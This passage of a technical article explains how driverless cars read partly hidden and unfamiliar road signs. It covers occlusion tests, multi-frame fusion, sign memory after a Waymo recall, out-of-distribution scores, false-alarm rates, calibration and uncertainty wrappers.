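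If the same leaf covers the 0 instead, the 6 is still visible. In a country where every limit is a multiple of ten, the sign can only be a 60.

An American stop sign can still be identified when a lorry hides its right half. Four of its eight corners, the red background and the letters ST remain visible, and only stop signs are octagonal.

Covering part of a sign can also make it look like a different sign. A strip of snow 4 cm wide along the left edge of the 8 in "80" hides about 2% of the sign's face and leaves a shape close to a 3. Snow is white, like the sign's background, so the digit looks complete and the classifier may read 30 with high confidence. A dark twig in the same place is less likely to cause that error, because it doesn't blend into the background.

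| Cover | Share hidden | What still fits |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf over the 6 of "60" | 8% | Nine speed limits |
| Leaf over the 0 of "60" | 8% | 60 only, if limits are multiples of ten |
| Snow on the left edge of the 8 of "80" | 2% | Looks like 30 |
| Lorry in front of half a stop sign | 50% | Stop only |

The last column is a useful second measure. It counts the sign designs that match the part left visible. A team can calculate it by laying the same cover over the official design of every sign on its list and comparing the results. If several designs match, a better classifier won't help, and the car needs another view or another source, such as a map that records the sign.

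### Designing a test with artificial covers

To find out what causes the errors, a tester has to vary the size, position and texture of the cover separately. For example, the cover might hide 10, 25, 50 or 75% of the sign. It might lie over the digits or symbol, run along the border, or extend in from one side, and it might look like flat grey card, leaves or snow. That makes 36 versions of each sign plus the uncovered original, although a few are impossible because the border makes up less than 75% of the face.

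As with simulated dirt on a lens, the covers used in testing should come from different pictures than those used in training. Training on one size of cover and testing on another is also worthwhile. *Now You See Me* (2023) describes an experiment of this kind with about 16,000 photographs of cars in 196 categories.

Detection and classification need separate scores. If the detector finds 160 of 200 partly hidden signs and the classifier names 120 of those correctly, detection recall is 80%, classification accuracy is 75%, and the system as a whole reads 60% of the signs. The 160 detected signs are probably the easier ones, so 75% overstates the classifier's accuracy on the full set. Running the classifier on hand-drawn boxes around all 200 signs gives a fairer figure.

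The usual rule for scoring a detector can also count a correct detection of a partly hidden sign as a miss. If a lorry hides the right half of a sign and the detector draws an exact box around the visible half, that box overlaps a box around the whole sign by only 50%. The German detection contest required 60%, so it would have recorded a miss. At that threshold, an exact box around the visible part fails whenever an object covers more than 40% of the sign's width from one side. The team should therefore either label the visible part as well as the whole sign, or accept a looser match.

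### Setting aside signs that nobody can read

Some signs are so covered that nobody could read them, and counting mistakes on them makes the classifier look worse than it is. To identify these signs, a team can show each image to five volunteers, for instance, and treat the sign as readable if at least four name it correctly. The volunteers need a "can't tell" option, and they should see the same crop as the classifier. If they saw the whole street, they might guess a speed limit of 30 because the road looks residential.

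In a hypothetical test of 200 partly hidden signs, a model reads 128 correctly, or 64%. If volunteers can read only 160 of the signs, including all 128 that the model read, the model reads 80% of the signs that people can read. Better training might help with the other 32 readable signs, but it probably won't help with the 40 that people can't read.

Those 40 signs still belong in the test report, because a worker behind a hidden roadworks sign is in as much danger as one behind a visible sign. The correct output for these signs is "sign present, unreadable", and the team can score how often the system gives it.

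### Grading real photographs in five levels

Testers who cover part of a sign artificially know exactly how much of it is hidden, but in photographs from the road somebody has to judge the amount. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chipmaker Qualcomm that labels each sign as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% hidden. Even a completely hidden sign can have a box in the camera image, because annotators mark the sign's position in three-dimensional laser-scanner data and software projects it into the image.

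The researchers trained four versions of a model to assign these levels. The table shows the version they judged the best.

| Share hidden, according to people | Model's precision | Model's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 74% |
| 25% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 52% | 57% |
| 75% | 44% | 36% |
| 100% | 58% | 59% |

These figures measure how well the model judges how much of a sign is hidden, not how well it reads the sign. The model gave the same label as people to only 36% of the signs they had labeled 75% hidden. Lazar and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels, which they call subjective because a mostly hidden sign looks much like one that is half or fully hidden.

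The model was better at the simpler task of judging whether anything hid the sign at all. It found 92% of the occluded signs, with a precision of 93%, but it also marked about a quarter of the fully visible signs as occluded. Using the model to remove occluded signs from a test would also remove many clear ones, so people should check its labels first.

The five levels also don't record which part of the sign is covered, so a leaf over the 6 and the same leaf over the border get the same label. The Qualcomm system partly makes up for this with a second label for whether a sign is readable, unreadable or seen from behind. A sign can be unreadable because of blur or severe wear as well as occlusion. Using camera and laser scanner together, the model correctly labelled 93% of readable signs and 90% of unreadable ones. Up to a tenth of unreadable signs could therefore still be labelled readable,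 and the classifier would have to guess what they show.

### What happened when networks trained only on visible signs

*Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (Gimaletdinova, Shaiakhmetov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained only on fully visible signs can read partly hidden ones. The researchers, from universities in Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, asked volunteers to photograph fully visible and partly hidden signs in city streets. This produced 5,746 photographs of 26 types of sign.

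The collection was very uneven. The three largest categories held just over half of the photographs, and the ten smallest together held 4.4%. One type of sign had only one fully visible example. The researchers therefore kept 12 common types, including give way, no stopping and a speed limit of 40, and added images from a public dataset.

A small network the researchers designed reached 96% accuracy. VGG16, an older network already trained on other images, reached 99% after they retrained all its layers. Two other networks reached only about 51% and 52% when just the last layer was retrained. As with CLIP on TS-1M, features learned from general photographs needed further training to work well on signs.

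The researchers then trained a network called YOLO11x on 11,000 images of fully visible signs. It scored 95% on visible signs and 64% on partly hidden ones, and it did particularly badly when more than 50–60% of the sign was hidden. Two other networks trained only on visible signs scored 56.25% and 52.08% on partly hidden signs.

Gimaletdinova and colleagues don't state how many images they tested, but their scores suggest possible sizes for the test sets. The scores of 56.25% and 52.08% match 27 and 25 correct answers out of 48. For the networks with only the last layer retrained, the exact scores of 50.63% and 51.9% match 40 and 41 correct out of 79. Larger test sets would fit too, so these sizes are only a guess. But if the main test had 79 images, the gap between 96% and 99% would be about two photographs, too few to justify choosing VGG16.

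The loss on hidden signs is too large to dismiss as sampling error. Even if both of YOLO11x's scores came from only 48 images, the 31-point gap would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The study therefore supports the conclusion that training only on visible signs hurts performance on hidden ones, but it doesn't establish by how much. Some of the gap could also come from a different mix of signs in the two tests.

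The evidence that real photographs of partly hidden signs fix the problem is weaker. The 64% and 99% figures come from different networks, and the researchers don't report separate scores for visible and hidden signs in the 99% test. They also don't say whether photographs of the same physical sign could appear in both training and testing, which could easily happen if a volunteer took several pictures of one sign behind the same tree.

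### Artificial covers compared with real ones

Real photographs of partly hidden signs are slow to collect. Gimaletdinova and colleagues tested artificial covers as a substitute by laying squares, stripes and other shapes over images of visible signs. They trained YOLO11x and their own network on these images, and the models scored between 55% and 82% on real signs that were partly hidden.

The researchers conclude that simulated covers alone are not enough. That seems right for squares and stripes, but the wide range of scores makes it hard to say more. YOLO11x scored 64% with no covers in training. Adding artificial covers helped it a lot if it was the network that reached 82%, but made it worse if it was the one that fell to 55%. The researchers leave open that better simulations might work, and suggest using realistic textures and mixing artificial images with real ones.

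A solid square doesn't reproduce the irregular edges of real leaves, the shadows they cast on the sign or the gaps that let parts of it show through. But realism may not be worth much extra effort. With worn signs, Irshad and colleagues found that realistic generated damage did only two percentage points better than simple blur and noise.

A stronger experiment would train the same network four times: on visible signs only, with artificial covers added, with real covers added, and with both. Each version would be trained on the same number of images and tested on the same real, partly hidden signs, none of which appeared in training. Reliably distinguishing 80% accuracy from 85% would require roughly 900 physical signs per version, or fewer if the team compares the versions' results on each sign.

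The same test set could show how models compare with people. The German contest didn't score hidden signs separately, and Gimaletdinova and colleagues didn't test human readers, so some of the signs that YOLO11x got wrong may have been impossible for anyone to read. Running the comparison twice would be useful, first on cropped images and then on video of the whole approach to the sign. If people do no better than the network on crops but much better on video, the network lacks context or extra views, and training it on more images with leaves won't fix that.

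A network can also be designed to prioritize the visible parts of a sign and disregard the hidden ones. Gimaletdinova and colleagues cite a 2022 method of this kind by Mannan and colleagues. It reached a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.79 on a mix of visible and occluded signs.

### How several frames help

A car gets many chances to see a sign, and something that hides it in one frame may be out of the way in the next. If each frame misses 10% of signs and the misses are independent, the chance that five frames all miss the same sign is

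$$0.1^5=0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. But suppose that branches hide one sign in ten for the whole approach, and that the camera always finds the others. Each frame still misses 10% of signs, and so do five frames together, or fifty.

Real roads are a mixture of the two. If a share $c$ of signs stays hidden throughout, and each frame independently misses a share $q$ of the rest, the share of signs missed in all $n$ frames is

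$$m_n=c+(1-c)\,q^n$$

With $c$ at 2% and $q$ at 8.2%, a single frame misses 10% of signs, as before. Five frames miss 2.0%, which is 2,000 times the rate expected if misses were independent. A team can estimate $c$ by plotting the miss rate against the number of frames. The rate at which the curve levels off is roughly the share of signs that stay hidden.

Whether a cover stays in the way depends largely on how far it is from the sign. As the car moves forward, its line of sight to the sign swings sideways past anything in between. If the sign stands a distance $s$ to the side of the camera's path, and the cover is a distance $d$ in front of the sign, then driving from $Z_1$ to $Z_2$ metres from the sign shifts the line of sight at the cover by

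$$s\,d\left(\frac{1}{Z_2}-\frac{1}{Z_1}\right)$$

A car passing a sign 5 m to the side sees it from a changing angle. As the car drives from 100 m to 25 m away, its line of sight to the sign shifts sideways by 1.5 m at a branch 10 m in front of the sign, which is enough to see past many branches. If the branch is only half a metre in front, the shift is 7.5 cm, so leaves that hide the number at 100 m will probably still hide it at 25 m.

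Consecutive frames add much less information than frames from different parts of the approach. At 25 frames a second, five frames span 0.16 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h moves 4.4 m. Starting from 60 m away, that shifts the line of sight by about 7 cm at the branch 10 m in front of the sign, so all five frames show nearly the same leaves in the same place. But waiting for a better view can leave too little distance to brake. If the number first becomes visible at 25 m, a car doing 100 km/h cannot slow to 60 before it reaches the sign, even with firm braking.

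Lazar and colleagues measured how tracking affects sign detection on a set of difficult drives where signs were often blocked from view. Without tracking, their detector had 73% recall and 66% precision. Adding either of two existing trackers removed some false alarms but also lost real signs, lowering recall to 68% and 69%. Those trackers assume that objects move fairly steadily across the image, but a sign moves and grows faster and faster as the car approaches. A tracker that accounted for this raised recall to 74% and precision to 71%.

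Recall rises by only one point, but this doesn't contradict the calculation above, because these scores count the sign again in every frame, and a car that misses a sign in some frames can still respond to it. On a much larger set of drives, the system missed 0.32% of signs in cities and 1.16% on motorways. The researchers attribute the difference to slower driving in cities, which gives the tracker more frames of each sign. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and city and motorway signs differ in other ways.

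Software can also combine the images themselves. Gimaletdinova and colleagues describe a 2023 algorithm by Luo and colleagues that merges several frames to reconstruct the complete sign. This can work when different frames show different parts of the sign, but merging cannot restore a digit that is missing from every frame.

### A simple rule for combining readings

If the software treats similar frames as independent, it can become very confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a leaf touches the first digit of an 80 sign, and in each of ten consecutive frames the classifier gives 60 a probability of 0.6 and 80 a probability of 0.4. The odds in favour of 60 are 1.5 to 1 in each frame. Treating the frames as independent means multiplying these odds, which gives $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, a confidence of 98%.

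The car then passes the leaf and gets one clear view of the sign, in which the classifier gives 80 a probability of 0.95. That is odds of 19 to 1 for 80, but the ten poor frames outweigh it, so the system still reads the sign as 60, with 75% confidence.

A simple remedy is to group frames that show nearly the same view and let each group count once. For each category $k$, the software adds up

$$S_k=\sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{t\in g}\log p_{t,k}$$

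where $g$ is a group of $n_g$ similar frames and $p_{t,k}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to category $k$ in frame $t$. The category with the highest total wins. In the example, the ten poor frames now count as one view with odds of 1.5 to 1, the clear view outweighs them, and the system reads 80 with a confidence of 93%.

A new group might begin whenever the sign has grown by a quarter in the image. For a sign first seen at 100 m, new groups would begin at 80 m, 64 m, 51 m and so on. The software should leave out frames in which the sign is unreadable. If the top category's lead over the next is too small, it should report the sign as unreadable.

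The rule assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate and that all categories are equally likely before the car sees the sign. It also can't detect an error that all the groups share. If snow makes the 8 look like a 3 from every distance, the system will read 30 with high confidence. The thresholds therefore have to come from tests on complete encounters, including some in which the sign stays partly covered throughout.

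Sign-reading software should also distinguish a hidden sign from a missing one. If a frame clearly shows an empty post where the software previously detected a sign, that detection may have been wrong. If a lorry blocks the view, the frame gives almost no information about the sign, so the software should keep its earlier reading.

### How long to remember

A car has to remember every sign, because even a fully visible one leaves the camera's view as the car passes, while its rule usually stays in force. A speed limit may apply as far as the next intersection, and a stop sign applies until the car has stopped and can safely cross.

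Ending the memory of a sign when something happens on the road therefore makes more sense than ending it after a fixed time. A 16 m lorry crossing at 20 km/h blocks the view for about three seconds, so a five-second timer would be long enough. But a slow queue of traffic could block the view for half a minute, and the timer would run out too soon.

A crash on 8 May 2026 shows the danger of mishandling hidden signals. A car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* retells the account Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it halted at the stop line. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. When the intersection appeared clear, the car moved into it and collided with a vehicle that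 came out from behind a large obstruction.

Waymo filed recall 26E087 in November 2026. It appears to cover the company's whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo had already updated the software remotely, starting in mid-September and finishing on 6 November, as TecnoAndroid and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* report.

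The car evidently detected the officer's signal and interpreted it correctly, since it stopped, so the failure came afterwards. TecnoAndroid concludes that the system did not store the gesture, which fits the sequence of events. But the planner might have stored it and given more weight to the apparently empty intersection. The two faults need different fixes, and the press accounts don't explain what the update changed.

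The vehicle that the car hit in this crash was hidden too. An obstruction concealed it, so the intersection looked clear. Software that treats a hidden area as empty makes the same kind of mistake as software that treats a hidden officer as gone.

How long the car should wait depends on the cost of each error. If $P$ is the probability that the officer's signal still applies, $C_m$ the cost of moving when it does, and $C_w$ the cost of waiting when it doesn't, the car should move only when

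$$P\,C_m<(1-P)\,C_w$$

If moving wrongly is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, $P$ has to fall below about 0.1% before the car should move. A passing lorry hardly changes $P$, but a wave from the officer or a clear view of an intersection that the police have left changes it much more.

To test this, a team can stage the scene on a track and block the car's view of the officer for 1, 3, 10 and 30 seconds. The car should stay stopped every time. In a second set of runs, the officer walks away while hidden, and the car should eventually detect this and either proceed or ask for remote assistance. The second set is needed because software that never moved again would pass the first.

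Relying on a remembered speed limit carries a similar risk when a new sign is partly hidden. A car that remembers a limit of 100 may detect a red-bordered circle at roadworks but be unable to read the number because leaves cover it. Keeping to 100 until it reads a new number would be wrong, because the unreadable sign is evidence that the limit may have changed. The planner should at least avoid speeding up, and should slow down if cones or workers around the sign suggest a lower limit.

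## Handling signs the system was never taught

When a sign is hidden, the car lacks information it could have used, but a new type of sign can cause errors even when the camera sees it perfectly, because the classifier's list has no correct name for it. The classifier will pick a wrong name unless another part of the system detects that the sign is unfamiliar.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar object

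An object can be unfamiliar in three ways, and each needs a different output.

| What the camera sees | Example | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| A known sign in an unfamiliar form | A 60 sign in an unusual typeface | "Limit 60" |
| A sign of a new category | A weight limit, for a classifier trained only on speed limits and stop signs | "Unknown sign", with its position, shape, colour and any legible text |
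| An object that isn't a road sign | A decorative blue board outside a shop | No sign |

*Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (Masana, Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) calls a new category of sign a novelty and an unrelated object an anomaly. It argues that novelties are harder to detect because they closely resemble the training signs, and that most earlier research had tested only anomalies. A known sign that is too blurred to read is a third case, for which the right output is "sign present, unreadable".

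If all these cases get a single "unknown" label, the planner can't distinguish a shop's board, which the car can ignore, from a new road sign, which might forbid the car to continue.

### Scoring how unusual an image is

Most rejection methods give each image a score that is higher the more unusual the image is, and flag the image if the score passes a threshold. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, describe the main families of score. The simplest uses the softmax output. The software takes the probability of the top category, known as the maximum softmax probability, and reverses its sign:

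$$s_{\text{softmax}}=-\max_k p_k$$

This requires no retraining, but it inherits the weakness of softmax, which depends only on the differences between raw scores. The energy score uses the raw scores $z_k$ directly:

$$s_{\text{energy}}=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The sum is the denominator of the softmax formula, so this method keeps the information that softmax removes by dividing by it. The table uses the same classifier as before, with the categories "limit 50", "limit 80" and "stop". Its rows show, in order, a clear 50 sign, the weight limit sign from the earlier example, and an image whose raw scores are all 10 lower.

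| Image | Raw scores | Top softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 50 sign | 9.0, 3.0, −1.0 | 99.7% | −9.0 |
| Weight limit | 4.0, 1.5, −1.0 | 91.8% | −4.1 |
| Scores 10 lower | −6.0, −8.5, −11.0 | 91.8% | 5.9 |

Softmax gives the last two images the same confidence, while their energy scores differ by 10. But the energy score also fails if a new sign produces large raw scores, as a weight limit sign with a bold "50" on it might.

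Another family of methods measures how far an image is from the known categories. Before the last layer, the network has converted the image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called its features. Engineers run the training images through the network and calculate, for each category, the average features $\mu_k$ and how much they vary, $\Sigma_k$. At run time the software measures the distance from the new image to each average, in units of that category's normal variation, and keeps the smallest:

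$$s_{\text{distance}}=\min_k\sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_k)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image is from a class average, relative to how much each feature normally varies. Suppose a network has two independent features, and the "limit 50" images average 10 on the first and 4 on the second, with typical variations of 2 and 0.5. An image at (14, 4) is 4 units from the average, which is only twice the normal variation. An image at (12, 6) is closer in plain distance, at 2.8 units, but its second feature is off by four times the normal variation. Its Mahalanobis distance is 4.1, compared with 2 for the first image, so it is more suspicious.

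Ordinary training doesn't require the images of a category to form a compact group, which makes distances less reliable. Masana and colleagues therefore trained a network on pairs of images. If $D$ is the distance between the features of two images, the penalty is

$$L=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 D^2 & \text{same category}\\[2pt] \tfrac12\max(0,\,m-D)^2 & \text{different categories}\end{cases}$$

Metric learning pulls images of the same category together and pushes different categories apart until they are at least $m$ away from each other. It has no softmax layer, so the network doesn't have to divide 100% of the probability among the known categories.

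### AUROC and the false-alarm rate

Researchers usually compare rejection scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown image scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. If four known images score 1, 2, 3 and 6 and two unknown images score 4 and 7, the unknown image scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

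AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a car has to use a single threshold. A more practical measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. Engineers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of new signs, then measure the share of known signs it wrongly flags as new.

Papers often report a similar figure called FPR95, but many define it the other way round. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as the share of unknown images that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. Under that definition, an FPR95 of 21% means the system misses 21% of new signs while raising false alarms on 5% of known signs. A team comparing two papers has to check which definition each one uses.

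### Results on road signs

Kirchheim and Ortmeier trained networks on the German benchmark and tested several scores over ten runs. AUROC was 99.0% for the softmax score, 99.1% for energy and 99.2% for Mahalanobis distance, so the theoretical advantage of energy made almost no difference. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, reached 99.8%.

These scores are nearly perfect, but the unknown images were random noise and photographs of rooms, landscapes, objects, plants and animals. A detector that can tell a road sign from a bedroom may still accept a weight limit sign as a speed limit sign.

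Masana and colleagues tested the harder case in 2018 by leaving some sign categories in the Chinese TT100K dataset out of training. They compared metric learning with ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score. The table shows the share of unknown images each method accepted as known signs when set to accept 95% of the known signs.

| Unknown images | ODIN | Metric learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.2% | 0.1% |
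| Patches of background | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| New signs, with similar categories kept together | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| New signs, with categories split at random | 20.9% | 21.1% |

In the third row, the researchers kept similar signs together, so that all the speed limits, for example, were either known or new. The last row uses a random split, so a "turn left" sign could be known and a "turn right" sign new. With the random split, both methods missed about one new sign in five, and metric learning no longer did better. This split is probably closer to what a car will encounter, because new signs are often variants of existing ones.

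Masana and colleagues also showed the network some unknown images during training so that it would learn to separate them from the known categories. Training on background patches almost eliminated errors on other background patches, but in the easier split it raised the share of new signs the network missed from 5.2% to 8.7%. Training a detector to reject walls and trees can therefore make it worse at rejecting unfamiliar signs.

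Results also depend on how the network learned its features. *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (2023) used features from a network trained to reconstruct German signs, not to classify them. A score based on the nearest training images had an AUROC of 97% against handwritten digits, 86% against everyday photographs and only 61% against random noise, although noise was the easiest case for Masana and colleagues. A high AUROC against one kind of unknown image is therefore poor evidence about another, and the test has to include real road signs from categories left out of training.

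### Checking a sign's colour and shape

Road signs follow a code, so software can also check whether a reading makes sense. Kirchheim and Ortmeier trained three networks, one each to name a sign's category, colour and shape, and wrote a rule for each of the 43 German categories. For example, if the category is "stop sign", the colour must be red and the shape an octagon. Each broken rule changes the image's score by a weight learned from the training data. Reading a stop sign on something that isn't octagonal adds about 4.9 to the score.

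The rules alone reached an AUROC of only 86%. Adding them to the ensemble raised its AUROC from 99.8% to 99.9%, a small but statistically significant gain. The rules also let engineers see why each alarm was raised, which a distance in feature space does not.

The three networks have to be separate. When they shared most of their layers, the AUROC of the rules alone fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. Networks that share layers tend to make matching mistakes, so a wrong category comes with a wrong colour and shape that fit it.

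The rules are also weakest on new signs that follow the national code. A weight limit sign misread as "limit 50" passes the rule for a 50 sign because it is round with a red border. The rules would catch a stop sign in the wrong color, such as blue, but few highway agencies put up such signs.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if new signs are rare. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is new, and the detector catches 95% of new signs while wrongly flagging 5% of known ones. Out of 100,000 signs:

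| | Signs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 95 |
| Known | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of signs is new, the detector catches a share $d$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of known signs, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, so it can't reveal this problem. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that AUROC can mislead when one group is much more common than the other. The detector in this example has an AUROC of 99% if the scores of known and new signs follow bell curves of equal width.

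The example is also optimistic. With the 21% miss rate that Masana and colleagues found on random splits, only 1.6% of the alarms would be real.

The share of real alarms rises sharply where new signs are more common. If one sign in 20 is new, perhaps because the car has just crossed a border, half the alarms from the same detector are real. The planner should therefore give alarms more weight there.

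### What the car can afford to do at each alarm

A driverless taxi that passes 1,000 signs in a day would get about 51 alarms from this detector, and roughly one of them would be real. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the car responds to each alarm.

| Response | Cost of 51 alarms a day |
|---|---|
| Save the image for later review | A little storage and data |
| Avoid speeding up because of this sign | A few slightly slower stretches |
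| Run a slower, more capable model | Some computing time |
| Ask remote assistance | About 25 minutes of staff time, at 30 seconds each |
| Brake hard or stop | About 50 needless stops, each with a risk of being hit from behind |

The first three responses are mild enough to use at every alarm. Braking hard is justified only if failing to brake for a real new sign is more than 53 times as bad as braking for nothing, because there are about 53 false alarms for each real one.

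The car can use a stricter threshold for the more demanding responses. Under the same bell curves, cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.1% of known signs reduces detection of new signs from 95% to 58%. The taxi would then get one false alarm a day and one real alarm about every two days, so more than a third of the alarms would be real. Staff could handle that easily, but the car would have to rely on the less demanding responses for the 42% of new signs it missed.

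These figures count each encounter once. As in the earlier sticker example, if one flagged frame in 50 were enough to raise an alarm, a 5% false-alarm rate per frame could cause false alarms on up to 92% of known signs. The team therefore has to set the threshold using whole encounters.

### Calibration and its limits

Rejecting new signs is a different problem from knowing how far to trust a reading of a known one. A classifier is well calibrated if its answers at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. To measure this, engineers group the readings by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of readings:

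$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

*Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses 20 groups to calculate calibration error. As a simpler example with two groups, suppose a classifier gives 800 readings at 99% confidence, of which 98% are right, and 200 at 80% confidence, of which 60% are right. The calibration error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20, or 4.8 percentage points, and 4 of those points come from the less confident readings.

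A common remedy is to divide the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Engineers choose the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on a separate set of images. With a temperature of 2, the classifier's confidence that the weight limit sign is a 50 sign falls from 92% to 73%. It still misreads the sign, and it will now have the same confidence in some real 50 signs seen in poor light.

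Calibration error also hardly changes when the system meets new signs. If one sign in 1,000 is new and the classifier misreads each new sign with 92% confidence, these mistakes add at most 0.09 percentage points to the calibration error. A team could therefore report excellent calibration for a system that confidently misreads every new sign.

Software can also output a set of possible readings instead of one. In conformal prediction, engineers use separate labelled images to choose a cut-off that puts the correct category in the set for, say, 95% of images. For a blurred sign the set might be "60 or 80", and the planner can take the lower limit. The 95% guarantee assumes that signs on the road are like those in the labelled images, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that it may fail when conditions change. In the extreme case of a sign type the system was never taught, the set can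 never include the correct category.

Reliable lower bounds on the probability of a correct reading also require a lot of data. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) calculated these bounds for ten German signs. After 1,000 training images, the bound barely reached 50% for one sign and was lower for the rest. After 10,000, the classifier could confidently identify two more signs, but at least one of the ten still had no reliable bound. A planner can use such bounds to decide which signs to trust.

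### Fraunhofer's uncertainty wrappers

Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IESE estimate a classifier's uncertainty with separate software called an uncertainty wrapper. Kläs and Sembach introduced the idea in 2019, using sign recognition as their example. The wrapper works without access to the classifier's inner workings and accounts for three reasons a reading may be wrong: the classifier's own limits, a poor image, and use outside the conditions the classifier was built for.

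To build the wrapper, engineers record conditions such as rain, darkness and dirt for a large set of labelled images. A decision tree then divides the images into groups with similar error rates, for example "dark and raining". For each group, engineers calculate an upper limit on the error rate. On the road, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports that group's limit.

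Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) extended the method to several views of the same sign in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. Their wrapper also uses how many views agree with the majority reading and how certain each reading was. They added nine simulated problems, such as haze and a steamed-up lens, to images of German signs, and used historical weather records and real street locations to choose realistic combinations.

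Taking the most common reading across ten frames reduced the average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%, and to 3.69% by the tenth frame. The wrapper could then guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72% for 65.9% of cases, with 99.9% confidence. A planner could act normally on those readings and more cautiously on the other third. Multiplying the frames' error probabilities as if they were independent gave badly overconfident results, as in the earlier example of a leaf across an 80 sign.

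The guarantee is probably weaker than the stated 99.9%. If every image were an independent trial, a group would need about 950 images with no errors to support a limit of 0.72%. But the images used to set the limits came from only 392 approaches to signs, each copied 28 times with different simulated conditions, so many show the same sign and are not independent.

The experiment also doesn't test new signs. Every image belonged to a known category, and the researchers left out the part of the wrapper that checks whether the classifier is being used outside its intended conditions. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) suggests basing that check on the car's GPS position. This would detect that a car with a classifier trained for Germany had crossed into Poland, but not that a German town had put up a new kind of sign.

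Methods like these may eventually become part of a standard. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* project is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 25223, a technical specification on uncertainty in AI systems.

### Edge-TSR's "unknown" label

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested a complete sign reader on unfamiliar signs. Their system, Edge-TSR, runs on the kind of small computer a car might carry and was trained on 41 categories of Indian road signs. One test video contained known signs with unusual shapes, materials or lettering, and signs from outside those categories.

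| | Busy city video | Unfamiliar signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection score (average precision) | 73.1% | 59.4% |
| Signs found and named correctly | 75.3% | 37.1% |

Detection fell by 14 points and correct naming by 38, so most of the additional errors came from the classifier. The detector did better because an unfamiliar sign still looks like a sign. The 37.1% figure combines known signs in unusual forms with entirely new signs, so it doesn't show how well the system handled either group. It also counts the same sign again in every frame where it appears. The video has 2,181 labelled views of signs, which would come from only about 44 signs if each was in view for 50 frames.

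Edge-TSR can output "unknown", and Mishra and colleagues show examples of its output. It correctly labelled one directional board of a new type "unknown" with 91% confidence, but it labelled a large decorative board a direction sign with 89% confidence. In two other frames, it labelled unfamiliar boards as direction signs with about 50% confidence.

These examples show that both outcomes can occur, but not how often. The researchers selected the frames, and they don't report how many new signs the system labelled "unknown" or how many known signs it gave that label by mistake. To estimate how often the system flags new signs, a team could drive past 100 different ones and count each one once. If the system flagged 60, the true rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Estimating how often it labels known signs "unknown" would require a separate count on known signs.

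The "unknown" label also doesn't test whether a sign is new. One rule assigns it when the classifier identifies a small object as an advertisement. In the rain video, the researchers attribute it to readings too inconsistent for the system to settle on a name. A new sign that resembles a known one would meet neither condition.

Edge-TSR's memory can make the problem worse. The system fixes a sign's name once at least three of the last five readings agree with an average confidence above 60%. After that it ignores any "unknown" readings, and another name can replace the first only if its average confidence is more than five points higher. If the decorative board's wrong name kept its 89% confidence, a correction would need more than 94%. The memory also raised accuracy in the busy city video by 10.6 points, so removing it would make the system worse at reading known signs. A better design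 might let a separate rejection score override the stored name. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't reliably abstain, and they recommend adding an energy or distance score.

### Matching a sign to its official design

Rejecting a new sign avoids a wrong reading, but the car still doesn't know the rule. One way to find it is to compare the sign with a library of official designs. A network converts each drawing into features once, in advance, and does the same for the camera image. The software then picks the closest drawing, or reports an unknown sign if none is close enough:

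$$\hat{k}=\arg\min_k\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(d_k)\rVert,\qquad\text{accepted only if the distance is below }\tau$$

Here $d_k$ is the drawing of category $k$. To add a sign, engineers add one drawing and its rule, without retraining the network. A car entering another country could load that country's library.

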